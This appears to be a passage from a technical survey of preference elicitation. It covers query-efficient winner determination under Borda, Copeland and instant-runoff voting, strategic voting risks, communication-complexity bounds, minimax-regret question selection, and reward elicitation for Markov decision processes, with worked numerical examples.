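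With Borda, asking all voters for their next choice in rounds can be wasteful. Suppose there are 101 voters and 20 candidates. Fifty voters rank A first and B second, fifty rank B first and A second, and the last voter puts A nineteenth and B twentieth. After two rounds only A and B can win, and they are tied. An elicitor that keeps asking everyone until the last voter names A makes 1,919 queries. Shah and Yu's method stops asking voters who have already named every candidate still in contention, so it continues with only the last voter and finishes after 219 queries.

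Another of their methods guarantees a ratio of at most 20√m for Borda, where m is the number of candidates and is at least five. Collecting complete rankings never takes more than m times the minimum, so this guarantee is better only with more than 400 candidates. Online platforms where people vote on one another's statements can have thousands of candidates. No method can guarantee a ratio below 3 for Borda, and it is not known whether any method can guarantee a constant ratio.

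The worst-case ratio is higher for rules that always elect a candidate who beats every other head to head, such as Copeland and maximin. In Shah and Yu's example, the result depends on how two voters rank the two candidates at the bottom of their ballots. Someone who knew which two voters mattered could prove the result quickly, but an elicitor that doesn't know has to read nearly half the ballots almost to the end. The ratio therefore grows in proportion to m.

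Real elections were much easier. Shah and Yu tested the pruning method on at least 7,000 sets of complete rankings for each rule. The median ratio was usually close to 2 and did not clearly rise with the number of candidates.

### How questions can encourage lying

Voters can have a reason to lie even when everyone submits a complete ballot. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with three or more candidates, this is true of every rule that lets any candidate win and isn't a dictatorship. Without money, VCG payments can't be used to remove that reason, and Conitzer and Sandholm show that questions that reveal other people's answers can give voters more reason to lie.

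In one of their examples, two voters hold an approval vote on A, B and C, with ties broken at random. Voter 1 is equally likely to approve A and B or to approve B and C. Voter 2 values A at 1, B at 3/4 and C at 0, and would approve A and B if voting honestly.

| Voter 1 approves | Voter 2's expected value from approving A and B | From approving only A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7/8 | 1 |
| B and C | 3/4 | 7/12 |
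| Average | 13/16 | 19/24 |

If voter 2 knows nothing about voter 1's ballot, voter 2 does slightly better by answering honestly. But suppose the elicitor asks voter 1 about A first, then chooses its later questions to finish as quickly as possible. It will then ask voter 2 about A first only if voter 1 approved A. If voter 2's first question is about A, voter 2 can therefore tell that voter 1 approves both A and B, and gains by falsely saying that it does not approve B.

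The remedy is to let each voter's next question depend only on that voter's own earlier answers, though other people's answers may still determine whether the elicitor asks it. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if voters also learn nothing except their own questions, elicitation adds no opportunities to manipulate beyond those in the ordinary vote. Next-best queries meet the first condition because each one asks for the voter's next choice. But the timing of a question can reveal how many people the elicitor has already asked, and Conitzer and Sandholm knew of no easy way to hide this.

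### How much voters must communicate

In a later paper, *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2004), Conitzer and Sandholm worked out how many bits voters must send in the worst case, whatever questions the elicitor asks. Their upper and lower bounds matched for every rule they studied except maximin and instant-runoff voting. De Panafieu and colleagues closed the gap for instant-runoff voting in 2026.

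| Rule | Growth in bits for n voters | Bits per voter with 1,024 candidates, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m | 10 |
| Instant runoff | n(log m)² | 100 |
| Knockout tournament of majority votes | nm | 1,024 |
| Borda, Copeland | nm log m | 10,240 |

The last row gives the amount of communication needed to send complete rankings. Borda and Copeland can therefore require nearly all of the voters' preference information, much as an auction does when bidders' valuations are unrestricted.

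Instant-runoff voting needs far less information because most voters never have to give most of their rankings. The elicitor first asks everyone for a favourite. When a candidate is eliminated, it asks only that candidate's supporters for their next choice among the remaining candidates. With n voters, the weakest of j candidates has at most n/j supporters, so each elimination requires at most that many new answers. With 100 voters and 10 candidates, the elicitor needs at most 241 answers, while complete rankings would take 900.

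De Panafieu and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. They use a fooling set, as Nisan and Segal did for auctions. In the smallest case, six voters cast these ballots:

- two rank A first, C second and B third;
- two rank B first, C second and A third;
- one ranks C first, A second and B third;
- one ranks C first, B second and A third.

Two voters rank each candidate first. If ties go to the earlier letter, C drops out, the other two tie at three votes each, and A wins. But if one of B's supporters had cast the ballot that ranks C, A, B, then B would drop out first and C would win by four votes to two. There are 180 ways to distribute the original six ballots among the voters. A wins in every one, but mixing voters' answers from two of them can change the winner, so the elicitor has to tell all 180 apart, which takes at least eight bits.

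If the candidates stand in a known order, such as left to right, and every voter prefers the closer of any two candidates on the same side of their favourite, the requirement falls to n log m. After naming a favourite, a voter only has to say whether the next choice is to the left or the right, which takes one bit.

Apart from any limit on bits, an online platform may show each visitor only some of the candidates and learn the overall results for those candidates. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, prove that such a platform can't always determine a plurality or instant-runoff winner, however many questions it asks, if every question leaves out at least one candidate. The two elections below show the problem for plurality when each question covers two candidates.

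| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First election | A, B, C | C, B, A | A, C, B | B, C, A | A |
| Second election | B, A, C | C, A, B | A, C, B | B, C, A | B |

In both elections, every pair of candidates ties at two votes each, so the totals for pairs can't distinguish one election from the other. The platform could tell them apart if it asked the same person about several pairs and linked the answers. The totals are enough for Borda, because a candidate's Borda score is the number of times voters prefer it to a rival, added up over all voters and rivals.

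### Measuring what is still at stake

An elicitor that has to stop early, before there is a necessary winner, needs some way to choose. Lu and Boutilier propose minimax regret. The regret of choosing a candidate is the winner's score minus that candidate's score, once all the ballots are in. Its maximum regret is the largest such gap that the missing answers allow, and the elicitor chooses the candidate whose maximum regret is smallest. In symbols, if s(x, v) is the score of candidate x under a complete set of ballots v, the elicitor chooses the a that minimises

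max over v and x of [s(x, v) − s(a, v)],

where v ranges over every complete set of ballots that fits the answers so far.

Suppose that only 60 of the 101 voters in the earlier plurality vote have answered, with 35 for A, 15 for B and 10 for C. The other 41 have yet to answer.

| Choice | Votes so far | Most that any rival could reach | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | B: 15 + 41 = 56 | 21 |
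| B | 15 | A: 35 + 41 = 76 | 61 |
| C | 10 | A: 35 + 41 = 76 | 66 |

A could finish at most 21 votes behind the winner, so the maximum regret of choosing it is 21. If the next voter chooses A, this falls to 19, because A gains a vote and B loses a potential one. If the next voter chooses C, it falls to 20, and if the next voter chooses B, it stays at 21. When the maximum regret reaches zero, A is certain to win or tie.

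The candidate with the smallest maximum regret may no longer be able to win. Lu and Boutilier give an example in which each voter's top two candidates get one point each. Suppose that, of 41 voters, ten give points to A and B, and ten give points to B and C. The elicitor knows only that the other 21 each give a point to A, C or both, and none to B. B will finish with 20 points. A or C will get at least 11 points from those 21 voters and finish with at least 21, so B can't win. But B can lose by at most 11 points, whereas A or C could lose by 21, so choosing B best protects against a very bad result.

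### Using regret to choose questions

Lu and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask next. At each step, the elicitor finds the candidate a with the smallest maximum regret and the rival w that could beat it by the most. It then asks the voter whose answer could reduce that gap the most. For each voter, it considers asking which of the two the voter prefers. If it already knows that, it considers asking how one of them compares with another candidate, because under Borda the gap also depends on how many candidates the voter ranks between a and w.

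The same method works with next-best queries. Suppose a voter has named three favourites out of ten, and neither a nor w is among them. In the worst case for a, the voter ranks w fourth and a last, which gives w six more points than a. If the voter's fourth choice is a, then w can be fifth at best, one point behind, so a single answer can reduce the worst-case gap by seven points.

Lu and Boutilier tested this with Borda on two sets of real rankings. One set came from people who ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the other from the 3,662 voters who ranked all 12 candidates in the Dublin North constituency in 2002. The table gives the average number of questions per voter needed to reach zero regret. The last column gives the number needed for a complete ranking.

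| Data and type of question | Chosen by regret | Chosen at random | Complete ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, comparisons | 11.82 | 20.63 | 25 |
| Dublin, comparisons | 18.57 | 31.22 | 33 |
| Sushi, next choices | 3.40 | 5.50 | 9 |
| Dublin, next choices | 5.47 | 8.38 | 11 |

The method needed between 38% and 56% of the questions required to learn a complete ranking, although Borda can require almost all of the voters' preferences in the worst case. Stopping earlier saved many more questions. In the Dublin data, 5.82 comparisons per voter reduced the maximum regret to 18% of its starting value, while random comparisons took 24.03 per voter to achieve the same reduction.

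The Dublin voters may not be typical, because only about 8% of the constituency's 43,942 ballots ranked every candidate, and people who did so may have had clearer preferences than the rest. In simulations with 20 candidates, the method needed more questions as voters' rankings became closer to random. Voters may also have to wait and return several times, because each question depends on everyone's previous answers. When the method uses comparisons, it lacks Conitzer and Sandholm's safeguard against leaks, since other people's answers influence which pair a voter sees.

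A group choosing a committee may accept an approximate result to limit the effort. In *Query-Based Committee Selection*, Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026) set a fixed limit on effort and asked voters to sort candidates into better and worse groups. In their simulations, repeatedly splitting the groups gave the best trade-off between effort and accuracy. Such comparisons depend on how one measures effort. Under one of their formulas, picking a favourite from four candidates takes half as much effort as picking the better two, while under another the values are nearly the same, at 7.5 and 8.

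### Policies for acting over time

Sometimes the outcome is a policy in the technical sense, a rule that says what to do in every situation that may arise. A Markov decision process is the standard model. It has a set of states, a set of actions, known probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. If f_π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under policy π, with later visits discounted, the policy's value is

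Σ f_π(s) r(s), summed over all states s, where r(s) is the reward.

People often find it hard to give precise rewards. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) treats this as an elicitation problem with one party. The elicitor knows a range for each reward and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It then asks bound queries, such as whether a reward is at least 1, to narrow the ranges that affect the choice.

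Suppose a maintenance robot can follow one of two policies. Under the first, it visits machine 1 ten times and machine 2 twice. Under the second, it visits machine 1 four times and machine 2 eight times. Each visit to machine 1 is worth 1, and each visit to machine 2 is worth r, which the elicitor knows only to be between 0 and 2. The policies are worth 10 + 2r and 4 + 8r, so either could be worse by up to 6. The elicitor asks whether r is at least 1. If it is, the second policy is at least as good, and if not, the first is better. Either answer reduces the maximum regret from 6 to zero without revealing r's exact value.

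In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier found near-optimal policies this way without learning the whole reward function. Computing the regret is harder than asking the questions, because there are so many policies to compare. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* restricts the comparison to policies that would be optimal for some possible reward. There can still be too many, so *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* keeps only some of them and revises the selection as answers come in. *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011) simplifies the questions when a reward is the sum of separate parts.

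With several parties, somebody first has to decide whose rewards count. The robot's owner, the people who use the machines and the company that maintains them may all care about the robot's policy. Bound queries can reveal what each party wants, but not how much weight to give each party's rewards.

The elicitor also has to compare different people's rewards. If one person's rewards make the first policy better by 6 and another's make the second better by 3, the sum favours the first. But if the second person had reported all rewards on a scale three times as large, the second policy would be better by 9, and the sum would favour it instead. Multiplying every reward by three doesn't change which policy that person prefers, so the elicitor can't find the right scale by asking which policy they would choose.

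The parties could instead vote on a joint plan, which Conitzer and Sandholm include among the things that agents might vote on. If one policy is better than another for every reward within a person's known ranges, the elicitor knows how that person ranks the two. Partial information about rewards therefore gives partial rankings, and the tests for possible and necessary winners apply. But even ten states with three actions each give 59,049 policies, many nearly identical, and under many rules, adding near-copies of a candidate can change who wins. De Panafieu and colleagues describe instant-runoff voting as one of the few common rules that avoid this problem, but it is also the rule under which it can be hard to know when to stop asking questions.

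### Strength of preference and the choice of rule

Like order queries in an auction, rankings don't show how much people care. Suppose 51 voters would each pay 1 to have X instead of Y, while 50 voters would each pay 10 to have Y instead of X. A majority vote chooses X, even though the voters would pay 500 in total for Y and only 51 for X. Money provides a common scale, but not a neutral one, because a rich person may pay more than a poor person for something that matters less to the rich person.

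An elicitor could instead assume that each voter has one unit of value to divide among the candidates. This limits how bad a plurality winner can be. With n voters and m candidates, the winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, each of whom gives it at least 1/m, so its total value is at least n/m². No candidate can be worth more than n in total, so the winner provides at least 1/m² of the maximum, which is only 1% with ten candidates. Even this weak guarantee depends on every voter having the same total value to divide.

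Without a common scale, the best outcome depends on the voting rule. Suppose 101 voters have these complete rankings:

- 45 rank A first, B second and C third;
- 25 rank B first, C second and A third;
- 31 rank C first, B second and A third.

Plurality elects A with 45 first choices. Under instant-runoff voting, B drops out, all 25 of B's ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 56 to 45. Borda gives A 90 points, B 126 and C 87, so B wins. The elicitor could prove any of these results without complete rankings, but it can't choose its questions or decide when to stop until the voting rule is set.
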